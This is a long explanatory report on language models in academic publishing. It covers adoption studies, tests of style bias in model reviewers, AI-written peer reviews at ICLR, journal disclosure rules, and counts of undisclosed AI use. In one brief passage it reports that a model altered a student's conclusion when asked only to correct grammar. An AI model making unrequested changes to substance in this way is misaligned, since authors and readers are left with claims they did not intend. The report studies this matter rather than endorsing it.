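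| Preprint server | All adopters | Asian names, institutions in Asia | "Caucasian" names, institutions in English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36% | 38% or 43% | 24% |
| bioRxiv | 53% | 89% | 40% |
| SSRN | 60% | 89% | 46% |

The table shows the increase in output after adoption. A second calculation gives an increase of 0.83 papers a year on arXiv, where these authors had averaged 2.38 in 2022. Output rose in 138 of 148 arXiv fields, including all 86 with at least 200 authors, so no single fast-moving field explains the result. The last two columns are approximate because software estimated authors' backgrounds from their names. For Asian authors in Asia on arXiv, Kusumegi and colleagues report an increase of 43.0% in the article and 37.7% in the supplement, and the lower figure is barely above the average for all authors.

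The pattern fits the idea that models help most where writing in English is hardest. The size of the gain is much less certain, because the method for identifying adopters is biased toward productive people. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of human-written abstracts. An author who posts one paper after 2022 then has a 5% chance of being wrongly counted as an adopter, and an author who posts ten has a 40% chance. Someone who stops posting can't be counted as an adopter, but can still end up in the comparison group. The researchers acknowledge that the date of adoption may depend on productivity, and they don't treat the estimates as firmly causal.

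The gain fell to 20% on arXiv and 16% on bioRxiv when abstracts counted as model-assisted only if a model had written more than half the text. Kusumegi and colleagues explain that the stricter cut-off puts many real users into the comparison group, which hides some of the effect. That is plausible, but it also produces fewer false positives, which would shrink the gain too, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

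Adopters also began citing papers that were about 0.4 years newer and had 2.3% fewer citations. By contrast, GPT-4o strongly favoured famous papers when Algaba and colleagues asked it for references without giving it a search engine. Authors evidently either don't paste in whatever a model suggests or use tools that search. The shifts are small, though, and in some comparisons they disappear once the researchers control for who wrote the paper.

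### When complex writing stops paying

Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether good prose was still associated with good research by checking which preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. They measured the complexity of the writing with an inverted Flesch score, which is higher for longer words and sentences. LLM-assisted abstracts were more complex on all three preprint servers.

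More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in papers without signs of language model use, but with a lower chance in model-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared for syllables per word and for promotional language, which made up 1.64% of the words in assisted arXiv abstracts and 0.97% in the others. The reversal was weak for sentence length, so most of the effect comes from vocabulary.

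They repeated the test on 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference that publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. The link reversed again when they used reviewers' scores to measure quality.

The reversal is consistent but small. On arXiv, a difference of 20 Flesch points, about the gap between a fairly hard abstract and an extremely hard one, raised the odds of publication by roughly 8% for unassisted papers and lowered them by about 16% for assisted ones. Part of this effect came from timing, since assisted papers tended to be newer and had had less time to get through review. After the researchers controlled for month and field, the effect was only about 4% in each direction. At ICLR, the same difference raised an unassisted paper's score by about a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale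 and lowered an assisted paper's score by slightly less.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex model-written language often disguises weak research. Their data don't quite show this, because they measured quality by reviewers' decisions. If reviewers rejected weak papers in elaborate prose more often, the prose didn't fool them. The result is better evidence that a reader who relied on prose alone would now misjudge papers.

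### What the method can miss

The method also almost certainly misses authors who rewrite a model's text thoroughly, as Kusumegi and colleagues say, and it covers only abstracts. The "assisted" group is therefore mostly people who left the model's prose visible in the most-read paragraph of the paper. If they are also less careful researchers, their papers would do worse in review, and the papers with the most model text, and so the longest words, would do worst. The reversal could appear even if models did no harm to anyone else's work.

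The researchers' estimates agreed moderately well with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector (a correlation of 0.64), and with their own estimates from the introductions of the same papers (0.59 on arXiv and 0.45 on bioRxiv). This level of agreement is reassuring for averages over thousands of papers, but too weak for labelling individual papers.

The study counted every co-author of an assisted paper as an adopter, although often only some of them do the writing. The results barely changed when the researchers counted only first and last authors, or only those named as writers in bioRxiv papers. The preprints also end in mid-2024, so the study covers models far weaker than the current ones.

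### Hedged papers score lower with model reviewers

With human reviewers, it is hard to separate style from substance because better researchers may write differently. A cleaner test gives reviewers the same paper in several styles. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance?*, did this with models as the reviewers. They sampled 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected, and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each paper in four ways:

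- as a native English speaker might write it, with a wider range of vocabulary and sentence types;
- as a non-native speaker might write it, with a narrower range but no grammatical errors;
- with high confidence, using fewer hedges and more boosters;
- with low confidence, using more hedges and fewer boosters.

The prompts required the model to keep every claim, number and citation. One sample passage originally called a task "challenging". The confident version changed this to "a clear methodological challenge" and the cautious version to "appears challenging". Between 57% and 80% of the sentences were unchanged. Six models then reviewed each version separately and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10.

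Whether a paper was written in native or non-native style made almost no difference to its scores. Each reviewer's averages for the two styles were within about a tenth of a point of each other, and none of the preferences was statistically significant. The rewrites were different enough to tell apart. When the researchers told the reviewers to give style substantial weight, GPT-5.5 preferred the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. Without that instruction, four of the six models gave native-style papers slightly better marks for clarity but didn't change the overall score, which is roughly what a fair reviewer would do.

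Confidence mattered much more:

| Reviewing model | Original | High confidence | Low confidence | High scored above low | Low scored above high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 40% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 36% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 36% | 10% |
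| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 55% | 19% |

The two versions tied on the remaining papers. Some of the differences look small, but they can decide whether a paper is accepted. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues' figures fit a penalty for hedging better than the reward for confident rhetoric they describe. The cautious version lost to the original with all six reviewers, while the confident version beat the original with only two. When the researchers added hedges to confident papers, scores fell with all three models they tried. Scores also fell when they added boosters to cautious papers.

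Saying that results "appear" to hold is a weaker claim than saying that they hold, so a reviewer might reasonably find a hedged paper less impressive and give it a lower score for significance. But all six models also gave the cautious versions lower scores for evidence, which the weaker claims can't explain because the tables and numbers hadn't changed.

The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per thousand words, close to the average of 14.5 that Hyland counted in articles from eight fields, although the two counts may not use identical word lists. The original machine learning papers had only 1.5. A level of caution that is ordinary in much of academia therefore lowered these papers' scores, and an author who hedges honestly would do worse with these reviewers than one who doesn't hedge. Whole-sentence disclaimers may have a different effect, since the AI reviewers that Liao and colleagues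 tested gave higher scores to paragraphs with added qualifications.

No human reviewers took part, so the result applies to people only so far as they let models do the judging.

### Reviews that models wrote

Many reviewers apparently let language models write at least part of their reviews. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated that models had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, classified 21% of the reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026 (15,899 reviews) as fully AI-generated, and over half as showing some AI involvement.

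Pangram sells detection software, and the post ends by urging conferences to adopt detection, so the figure needs an outside check. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested the software on reviews of known origin. It caught 98.3% of the fully generated reviews and flagged none of the human ones, though the human reviews date from 2017 or earlier and may have been in the software's training data. It also labelled as AI-written 3.1% of the reviews that a model had only polished.

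That last error alone can't account for much of the 21%. Even if 40% of ICLR's reviewers had only polished their text, the error would add little more than one percentage point. Reviews that a model expanded from a reviewer's own notes are harder cases. Saha and colleagues think the 21% probably includes some reviews that a model only partly wrote.

*Sem-Detect* (2026), a competing method that looks at the points a review makes, classed 5% of reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers as fully generated and 61% as human reviews refined by a model. Pangram's tool put these figures at 24% and 32% on the same sample. The true labels are unknown. Both methods detected a model's involvement in more than half of the reviews, but they give different estimates of how many reviewers also left the judgement to a model.

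### How those reviews differ from human ones

Abdulhai and colleagues compared 18,000 ICLR 2026 reviews of 9,000 papers, each of which had one review that Pangram classed as entirely human-written and one it classed as entirely AI-written. According to the abstract, the AI-written reviews gave scores a full point higher. The more reliable figure is the 0.3-point gap in the results section, which gives averages of 4.43 and 4.13.

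Emi also found that scores rose with the amount of AI in a review, and argues that reviewers must therefore be leaving the judgment to AI as well as the wording. This is plausible, but reviewers who use AI may also be more lenient. Models working alone give much higher scores than the ICLR gap suggests. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI reviewing agents score 60 ICLR papers. The average was 7.3 for agents built on GPT and 6.1 for those built on Claude, compared with 4.3 for the human reviewers. Perhaps many people who submit a model's review still choose the score themselves.

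Human reviewers were 32% more likely than AI reviewers to praise a paper's clarity, 58% more likely to criticise it, and 32% more likely to comment on the relevance of the research. AI reviewers were 136% more likely to raise reproducibility and 84% more likely to raise scalability. A second model categorised the reviews, so the exact percentages depend on how it categorised them.

More attention to reproducibility might make research more open to checking, and less attention to clarity might spare authors with awkward English. But the points may be stock phrases that fit any paper and so tell readers little about the one under review. In the test by Baumann and colleagues, the words "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no comparable phrase in the human reviews appeared for as many as 1%.

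The agents also agreed with one another much more than human reviewers did. On Longino's account of objectivity, criticism works because critics bring different background assumptions. Three reviews from the same model all rest on the same assumptions, which defeats part of the purpose of having several reviewers. In the real ICLR reviews the effect was much smaller, though AI-written reviews of different papers still resembled each other more than human-written ones did.

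Human scores also predicted ICLR's acceptances better than AI scores did. Given a random accepted paper and a random rejected one, the average human score ranks them correctly about 82% of the time, and the average AI score 71%. This comparison favours human scores because papers typically had more human reviews to average, and the committee used the human scores in its decisions.

AI reviews can be useful. Baumann and colleagues describe a survey at another conference, AAAI 2026, which openly supplied AI reviews alongside human ones. Participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors, but thought them more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to make technical errors of their own. Using models for both writing and reviewing may be a bigger danger. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers gave papers higher scores after a model had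 rewritten them, even though the rewriting added no new science.

### Whether fluent text gives non-native writers a fairer hearing

Losing prose as a clue has a benefit if the clue was unfair, and there is some evidence that it was. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite an experiment published in 2020 by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, in which academics rated identical research lower when the abstract was in non-native-like English. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues called the evidence preliminary. Saposnik and colleagues found that submissions to the journal *Stroke* from countries where English isn't the main language had lower priority scores and acceptance rates, even after adjustment for other differences. Their study couldn't rule out every difference in the research itself, but together the two studies make a reasonable case that reviewers were marking down some authors for their English.

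It follows that polishing should help these authors, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Asian authors' larger gains in output were in preprints, which don't have to pass peer review. Kusumegi and colleagues didn't test whether polishing made a given author's paper more likely to get through review. *Style Over Substance?* found no native-speaker advantage, which is encouraging, but it used model reviewers and "non-native" prose that was already free of errors.

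Reviewers may also have learned to distrust polished text. Emi found that ICLR submissions with more AI-generated text received lower scores, which could reflect weaker research or reviewers' irritation at a familiar style. If irritation plays a part, it most affects non-native English speakers, who need the tools most and would now be marked down for smooth English instead of awkward English. Randomly assigning reviewers to read the same non-native speaker's manuscript with or without a model's polish would largely settle whether the style itself lowers scores.

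Kusumegi and colleagues also warn that editors who can no longer judge papers by their prose may rely instead on the authors' reputation and institution, which would undo much of the benefit for researchers at little-known universities. Hiding authors' names from reviewers helps, but the editor who decides whether to send a paper for review usually still sees them.

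## What journals require authors to disclose

Reviewers can no longer infer much from a manuscript's prose, so they depend on authors to tell them what a model did. Most leading journals now require this disclosure. Editors broadly agree that people are responsible for everything in a paper, but they disagree about whether authors must declare using a model to correct grammar and how detailed a declaration should be.

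### What nearly all the rules share

Two organisations have strongly influenced the rules. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes recommendations for medical journals, and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises editors in every field. Both bar AI tools from authorship because a tool can't take responsibility for the work. COPE's *Generative AI Policy* adds that a tool isn't a legal entity, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement.

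Human authors are therefore responsible for every sentence, including any a model produced. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, they have to review and edit a model's output, make sure it contains no plagiarism and cite sources in full. They may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. Authors' responsibility for the text is the part of the rules that matters most for whether claims match the evidence. If a model changes "may lower" to "lowers", the authors are responsible for the overstatement, but the responsibility doesn't help them notice it.

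Authors also have to declare their use of AI. ICMJE wants them to do so at submission and to describe the use in the cover letter and, where appropriate, in the paper. In January 2026 ICMJE added a section to its recommendations, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, which asks authors to name the tool and say why they used it. The section also says that reviewers and editors shouldn't upload a manuscript to an AI system that can't guarantee confidentiality unless the authors agree. ICMJE warns that journals may have to take corrective action when authors hide their use of AI, and in some circumstances may treat it as misconduct.

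### How many journals have a rule

He and Bu collected the AI policies of 5,114 journals, all in the top quarter of their fields by citation impact. In January 2025, 3,556 of them (70%) allowed authors to use AI but required disclosure. Another 1,529 had no identifiable policy, 27 banned authors from using AI, and two allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure, raising the share to about 85%. Most of these journals previously had no policy. Bans were still very rare.

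Some of that increase may not be real. The researchers gathered the January policies by hand and the October ones with an automated web search, which may have found rules that people had missed. A language model then sorted the policies, a second model checked the sorting, and people settled the disagreements. Most disagreements were over journals that called their policy "open" but still required a declaration. The researchers classified these as requiring disclosure, which is partly why only two journals count as open.

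Most journals that require disclosure ask for it in the Methods section, just before the references, or in the acknowledgements. A few ask for it only in the submission system or the cover letter, which does little for openness because readers don't see either.

Of the journals that allow AI, 96.8% permit help with writing and editing, and 62.9% permit grammar checking. Journals that permit writing help would presumably permit grammar checking too, so the lower figure probably reflects policies that don't mention grammar separately. "Writing and editing" is also too broad a category to show how many journals would accept a Discussion drafted by a model. These figures cover only journals' policies, and few authors have so far disclosed what those policies ask for.

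### The rules revised in 2026

On 10 September 2026 Springer Nature, one of the largest scientific publishers, announced a change of approach in *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance*. Its editors are now to consider how authors used AI, what effect that could have had and whether people kept proper oversight, and no longer just whether they used it. The publisher describes three levels:

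- Improving language or cleaning data carries fairly limited risk.
- Suggesting methods, finding patterns in data or helping to interpret results needs more oversight and more transparency.
- Generating conclusions remains forbidden.

According to Usher Institute's *Here's what the publishers exactly said about AI use*, Springer Nature's earlier definition of AI-assisted copy editing covered changes to wording and formatting but excluded "generative editorial work and autonomous content creation". The new announcement adds a scale of risk. Authors still have to make "appropriate" declarations, but the announcement doesn't define "appropriate" for someone who has only used AI to polish a text.

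In *Responsible use of large language models in manuscript authorship* (2026), De Cassai, Dost and colleagues asked editors of anaesthesia and pain medicine journals to rate a list of statements anonymously over several rounds. The editors agreed that authors may use models for limited tasks if they fully disclose the help and check the output, but must not use them to generate data, references, conclusions or whole manuscripts. Only 53 of the 147 eligible journals took part, and editors with strong views on AI were probably more likely to reply.

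Oxford University Press (OUP) revised its guidelines on the same day as Springer Nature. *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) reports that book and journal authors must disclose "any significant use" of AI tools and verify the output. OUP made the change after surveying more than 2,600 researchers, 74% of whom were unclear about what they should disclose. One respondent admitted to usually hiding any AI use because the disclosure rules were unclear. The word "significant" covers drafting a section with a model, but it leaves unclear whether authors must disclose using one to translate a section.

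The American Astronomical Society (AAS) has a simpler rule for its journals. From autumn 2026, every new submission must include a statement on AI use, for which the society provides sample wording. The rule covers text, code and figures that authors made with AI while preparing the manuscript, but not their use of AI in the research more broadly. Requiring a statement from everyone has the advantage that readers can't take a missing statement to mean that the authors used no AI. PLOS, a large open-access publisher, has also updated its policies, and PLOS Medicine (2026) explained them in an editorial on 2 December.

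The *European Journal of International Law* (EJIL), published by OUP, went further in July 2026 by limiting how much a model may contribute. Akira Kato sets out the policy in *Generating the New World* (2026) on EJIL: Talk!, the journal's blog. A submission must make a significant intellectual contribution, and the named authors' share must clearly outweigh the AI's. A paper fails if the model did work that would have made a human a co-author. Authors must also disclose AI use, and breaches can bring severe sanctions.

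Kato objects that scholars have no clear practice for deciding when a human research assistant deserves co-authorship, so editors can't borrow one for models. Even collecting literature takes judgement about what is relevant, and an editor who wasn't there can hardly tell who exercised it. Niccolò Ridi, another contributor to the blog, finds the policy "carefully worded and wisely narrow", but Kato's objection seems strong as far as enforcement goes. The test also assesses who deserves credit, not whether a paper is objective, since authors who did all the thinking themselves can still overstate their findings.

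International relations journals have taken a similar position. In IA over AI, a joint pledge begun in summer 2026, 35 journals commit to valuing human intellectual labour over AI in what they accept. Each journal keeps its own detailed rules.

### Whether polishing needs a declaration

Disclosure policies differ most on help with language. ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* accepts spelling and grammar checks as generally legitimate, but still expects authors to disclose whether and how they used AI. Amsterdam University Press' *AI Policy* requires authors to give the type of tool, the date and the use, and explicitly includes proofreading and help with translation.

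Polar Research's *LLMs (such as ChatGPT) and other artificial intelligence tools* does not require authors to disclose using a model to remove errors from text written by a person or to make it more concise. They should disclose other uses at least in the acknowledgements. If reviewers find references that appear to be invented, the editors permanently reject the paper unless the authors can show that the references are real.

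According to Kato, law journals under the general policies of Cambridge and Oxford also tend to exempt minimal uses such as language checking. EJIL's editors, Sarah Nouwen and Michael Waibel, nevertheless opened their editorial on the new policy by disclosing that they had used a grammar-check programme because they are not native English speakers.

When the Open Library of Humanities consulted its editors, some replied that AI tools are now so common that authors couldn't realistically declare every use (*AI Policy Editorial Consultation Report*, 2026). The publisher's *OLH Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) doesn't require its journals to print a declaration with every article.

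A few journals treat some kinds of AI help as misconduct. Review of International Affairs' *Policy on the use of generative AI tools* allows models only for improving grammar, spelling, punctuation and clarity, and treats using them to draft a substantive section as a breach of research integrity. The philosophy journal *Ethics* regards taking sentences from a generative AI tool and presenting them as one's own as plagiarism. One reader of Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* thought this rule would stop a reviewer from adopting a model's suggestions for softening a harsh report, but another replied that this was only editing.

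An author who accepts a model's rewording of a long sentence could therefore have nothing to declare at *Polar Research* but need to provide a dated declaration at Amsterdam University Press. At *Ethics*, on a strict reading of the policy, the same author could be committing plagiarism. These differences can understandably confuse researchers who publish in several places.

### One Discussion section under three rules

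The Recife team might write its Discussion in Portuguese, then ask a model to translate and polish it. The model might do more than the team asked, or the team might ask for more. The table applies three of the rules to each step. One comes from a journal about the polar regions, which would not be a suitable place for a blood-pressure trial but has an unusually clear exemption.

| What the model did | ICMJE | Springer Nature | Polar Research |
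|---|---|---|---|
| Translated the team's text | Declare in cover letter and paper | Probably limited risk; "appropriate" declaration | Declare in acknowledgements |
| Corrected errors and shortened sentences | Declare in cover letter and paper | Limited risk; "appropriate" declaration | No declaration |
| Suggested better sleep as a reason for the fall in blood pressure | Declare; editor considers it in context | More oversight and transparency | Declare in acknowledgements, perhaps also in Methods |
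| Wrote the concluding paragraph | Declare; editor considers it in context | Not permitted | Declare in acknowledgements |

Whether authors must disclose translation is partly a matter of interpretation. *Polar Research* exempts corrections and cuts to text written by a person. A translation is neither, but an author could reasonably think the exemption covers it.

The rules differ less than the table suggests on the error that matters most here, an unnoticed change in the strength of a claim. Suppose the model translated *pode reduzir* ("may lower") as "lowers" and nobody noticed. Under ICMJE's rule, readers would learn that the team had used a named tool for translation and polishing. That might make a careful reader wary, but the reader couldn't find the changed verb because the Portuguese original isn't in the paper. If the model made the same change while tidying the team's own English,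 readers of *Polar Research* wouldn't know that a model had been involved. Readers could check far more if the team kept its original draft and offered it on request.

### Detailed disclosure as part of the research

*On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences urgently need to require detailed declarations of AI use, and that researchers should treat writing them as part of the research. Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, formed this view while helping to select papers for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms.

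The SODA conference received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers assigned to Kretschmer, at least 12 were of low quality and relied heavily on AI. Half of the 12 were obvious. The others were harder to spot, and one got good scores from experts who read its polished opening pages but didn't notice that the later proofs had no substance. The conference requires its committee to read only the first ten pages, so authors who can produce ten good pages have an advantage. Another team admitted that a model had written their entire submission and that they had never read it. They wanted to see whether such a paper could get past the referees.

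SODA already required authors to disclose AI use. Kretschmer thinks the rule was too vague to be useful, that authors who broke it rarely faced discipline, and that only a few honest authors gave enough detail to help a reviewer. These problems support a clearer rule with real penalties, but they equally support the view that dishonest authors will ignore any rule. Kretschmer accepts that declarations won't solve every problem.

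Kretschmer's two-sentence declaration shows that a disclosure can be both short and detailed. It names GPT-5.6 Sol, lists the tasks it was used for (finding and checking facts, recalling words from their definitions and helping with the bibliography), and states that a human did all the writing. Readers can therefore tell which parts of the essay to check again.

Declaring how a language model was used makes work more open to checking, but the effect on the accuracy of claims depends on the field. A proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it, so a declaration in mathematics mostly helps referees decide where to spend their time. Readers of a clinical paper can't rederive the explanation of why blood pressure fell, so if they know a model suggested it, they have good reason to ask which explanations the authors left out.

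### The case against submitting every prompt

Some researchers want authors to submit all their prompts and the model's replies. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* (Earp, Schüklenk and colleagues, 2026) describes their argument. A statement that ChatGPT "partially generated" an article could mean that it wrote 1% or nearly all of it, and only the conversation record would show whether the named authors had earned their credit. Supporters compare submitting this record to submitting ethics approval for clinical trials, which authors already do.

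Earp and colleagues, who edit journals, reply with eight objections. The most serious is that the rule would miss the people it is meant to catch, because someone who had put their name on a paper written by a model would not declare it. Honest authors would face a lot of work, since an ordinary project can produce dozens of conversations and hundreds of prompts, and a large one with several authors and models could fill thousands of pages. Some of them would stop declaring as a result.

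Reviewers would also have to read all this. Journals choose reviewers for their knowledge of a subject such as Egyptian archaeology, which doesn't help them judge from a chat transcript how much of a text is the author's own. Earp and colleagues expect that the files would mostly go unread.

Earp and colleagues also worry that people will stop asking naive or unpopular questions if they know others will read their prompts. They cite a study of people who share a chatbot account, based on 245 survey responses and 36 interviews, in which some participants avoided personal topics or deleted their history. They call this evidence preliminary, and scholars drafting papers may behave differently. Their point about fairness is stronger. Researchers who write in a second language, have a disability that affects writing, care for others or lack support staff gain the most from these tools, so a rule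 that discouraged using them would hurt these researchers most.

An AI tool is most like a paid copy editor, who doesn't sign the paper and whose drafts journals don't collect. Journals also don't ask for minutes of authors' meetings or a record of which co-author wrote which paragraph, but an AI tool is only partly comparable to a co-author. A co-author signs the paper and can answer questions about it, and journals bar AI from authorship because it can't.

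Most of this dispute is about credit. A full record could also help readers check whether claims match the evidence, a benefit neither side stresses. It contains each request and the text before and after the edit. Since the wording of a request can make claims bolder or weaker, readers could see what the author asked for and which claims changed.

Under its policy *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies*, the Royal Society may ask authors for their prompts and outputs. This gives most of the benefit of having every author submit them, with a small part of the work, as long as authors keep a record. Only 36% of the researchers in OUP's survey did. The medical journal PJOHNS, in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, asks authors for the full prompt, the tool's version, and the date and time, but only where a model generated research results.

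Earp and colleagues similarly propose that authors choose one of three statements for every paper: they used no generative AI, they used it only to copyedit text that people had drafted, or they used it substantively, in which case they would describe how. They would supply prompts only where readers need them to judge the results, for example when a model analysed data. Authors who wanted to show how much they had contributed could disclose more.

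*Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (Hosseini, 2025) argues against mandatory disclosure, which its researchers had earlier supported. They now think that a model's help with writing is falling below the level that deserves acknowledgement, that authors often can't say which words came from the model, and that declarations could increase bias against non-native speakers of English. The three-statement declaration avoids the problem of identifying the model's words by having authors state what kind of help they had. Voluntary disclosure would reduce openness, because readers couldn't tell whether a paper without a statement was written without AI help or its authors had chosen not to mention it.

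### Disclosure in proportion to risk

Aldawsari (2026), in *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, tries to protect authors from this bias by separating what editors learn from what readers learn. Authors would tell the journal about every use of AI at submission. How much the published paper disclosed would depend on the risk that AI had influenced the science, ranked in four tiers. Help with grammar and spelling might need no public statement, while major writing or help with drawing conclusions would need a clear description. A paper with several uses would follow the rule for the riskiest one, and readers could ask to see what the authors had told the editor.

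Disclosing AI copyediting to editors, and to readers only on request, is a sensible way to spare readers statements about minor corrections. It protects authors less than it seems to, because editors decide whether a paper goes out for review, and an editor who distrusts AI-polished English would still see the declaration. It is also slightly less open, since readers have to suspect something before they ask.

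Both Aldawsari and Springer Nature assume that help with language poses little risk to the content. The editing experiments give this only mixed support, since a model changed one student's conclusion even when asked to correct grammar. A scale based on the author's request will miss unrequested changes.

The scale might be better if it depended partly on where in a paper authors used the model, because a model's errors are easier to check in the Methods section than in the Discussion. An editor could reasonably exempt grammar help in the Methods and still ask for a statement about model use in the Discussion and abstract.

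These proposals do little for the remaining sense of objectivity, prose free of promotion. A reader who knows that a model polished an abstract may discount the word "groundbreaking", but the word remains in the abstract. Editors can ask authors to remove it without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it.

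## How much use goes undisclosed, and whether it can be proved

Most leading journals ask authors to state when a language model helped them write a paper, but very few published papers contain such a statement. How much use goes undisclosed depends on what counts as use and on how the journal asks. Undisclosed use is much harder to prove in a particular paper, because word counts that can estimate use across a million abstracts are weak evidence about any one of them.

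### Growth in journals with and without a policy

He and Bu grouped their 5,114 leading journals by whether the journal had a policy on authors' use of AI. For each month from January 2021 to June 2025, they used Liang and colleagues' mixture method to estimate how much of the text in the journals' 5.2 million abstracts came from a model. From 2023 the share rose steeply in both groups, and the monthly growth rates did not differ significantly. The two groups' shares also rose in parallel within each broad domain, in English-speaking and other countries, and in journals with many or few open-access articles.

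This is good evidence that the policies haven't slowed the spread of language models. Most of them were unlikely to, since they allow AI and ask only for a statement. The comparison is also imprecise because He and Bu don't know when each journal adopted its policy. A journal that introduced one in December 2024 counts as having a policy throughout, although almost none of its authors had seen it. In The Scientist's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Bu says researchers are "voting with their keyboards" because they find the tools valuable.

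### Seventy-six papers and a ratio of 40 to 1

Counting disclosures requires the full text of papers, and He and Bu were able to download 164,579. A program searched them for words such as "ChatGPT" and "assist", and a language model then separated statements about help with writing from descriptions of AI used in the research itself. Of the 75,172 papers from 2023 onwards, 76 disclosed AI help with writing, about one in a thousand. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later. Two thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy, which is about the share of journals that have one, so the policies may not have prompted these disclosures.

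For the first quarter of 2025, He and Bu divided the estimated share of model-written text by the share of papers with a disclosure and got about 40. They interpret this as 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use for every one that discloses it, and Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) also reported that one in 40 suspected papers admits to it. But the ratio compares a share of text with a share of papers, so it doesn't show how many papers used AI for each one that disclosed it. At a disclosure rate of 0.43%, a ratio of 40 means that models wrote about 17% of the text. That could be all the text in 17% of the papers or smaller amounts in more of them. If half the papers contained some, there would be about 116 users for every discloser. The 17% is itself probably too high, because the mixture method attributes a few per cent of the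 text to models even in papers older than ChatGPT. Subtracting three points from it lowers the ratio to about 33 to 1.

Some undisclosed use also broke no rule. About 30% of the journals had no identifiable policy in January 2025, and many papers from early 2025 were submitted months earlier, under older rules or none. Some journals exempt grammar correction, and others collect declarations only in a cover letter or submission form, where a search of published papers can't find them. The grammar exemption probably explains only part of the gap, since the mixture method mostly doesn't pick up light proofreading. But He and Bu can't distinguish drafting from heavier polishing, which some authors may in good faith regard as exempt.

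Gray's *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* avoids the mismatch between text and papers by counting articles. It found a disclosure in 1,551 of the roughly 2.6 million articles from 2024 in Web of Science, or 0.06%. If models helped with only 10% of those 2.6 million articles, which is a low estimate, there were about 170 assisted articles for every disclosure. The search certainly missed some disclosures, but it would have had to miss nearly all of them to explain the gap.

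### Counts from single fields

Researchers who examined one field or publisher found more disclosures. Ans, Maggio and colleagues (2026), in *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, checked 2,046 research articles from the first half of 2025 and found a statement about AI in 51 of them. Only about 30 of these concerned editing or drafting. Another 12 described software that transcribed interviews, and a few stated that the authors had used no AI. Twelve of the 13 journals that published such statements gave authors guidance on disclosure, but so did seven of the nine journals that published none.

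Medical publishers have also counted how many submitted manuscripts disclose AI use. At 49 BMJ Group journals, 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts did, according to *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026), a summary by the science editors' association EASE. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* (Matsubara, 2026) cites a rate of about 6% at 13 JAMA Network journals between August and October 2025.

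A news report on the BMJ study, carried by the blog Awesome Capital (2026), adds that the odds of disclosure were 75% higher for authors in South America and 28% higher for authors in Europe than for authors in Asia. Yet South Korea and China had some of the highest usage estimates in Holzwarth and colleagues' data, so the authors who rely on models most may be among the least willing to say so.

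Disclosure rates are far higher at computer science conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosure statements in 64% of submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and in 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference.

| Collection | Period | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
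| Articles in Web of Science (Gray) | 2024 | 0.06% |
| Published papers, many fields (He and Bu) | January–March 2025 | 0.43% |
| Medical education journals (Ans and colleagues) | January–June 2025 | 2.5% |
| One ophthalmology journal (*Lexical Diffusion*) | January 2024–May 2026 | 4.4% |
| Manuscripts sent to BMJ Group journals (EASE) | up to 2024 | 5.7% |
| Manuscripts sent to JAMA Network journals (Matsubara) | August–October 2025 | about 6% |
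| EMNLP papers (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | 2025 | 40% |
| ICLR submissions (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | 2025 | 64% |

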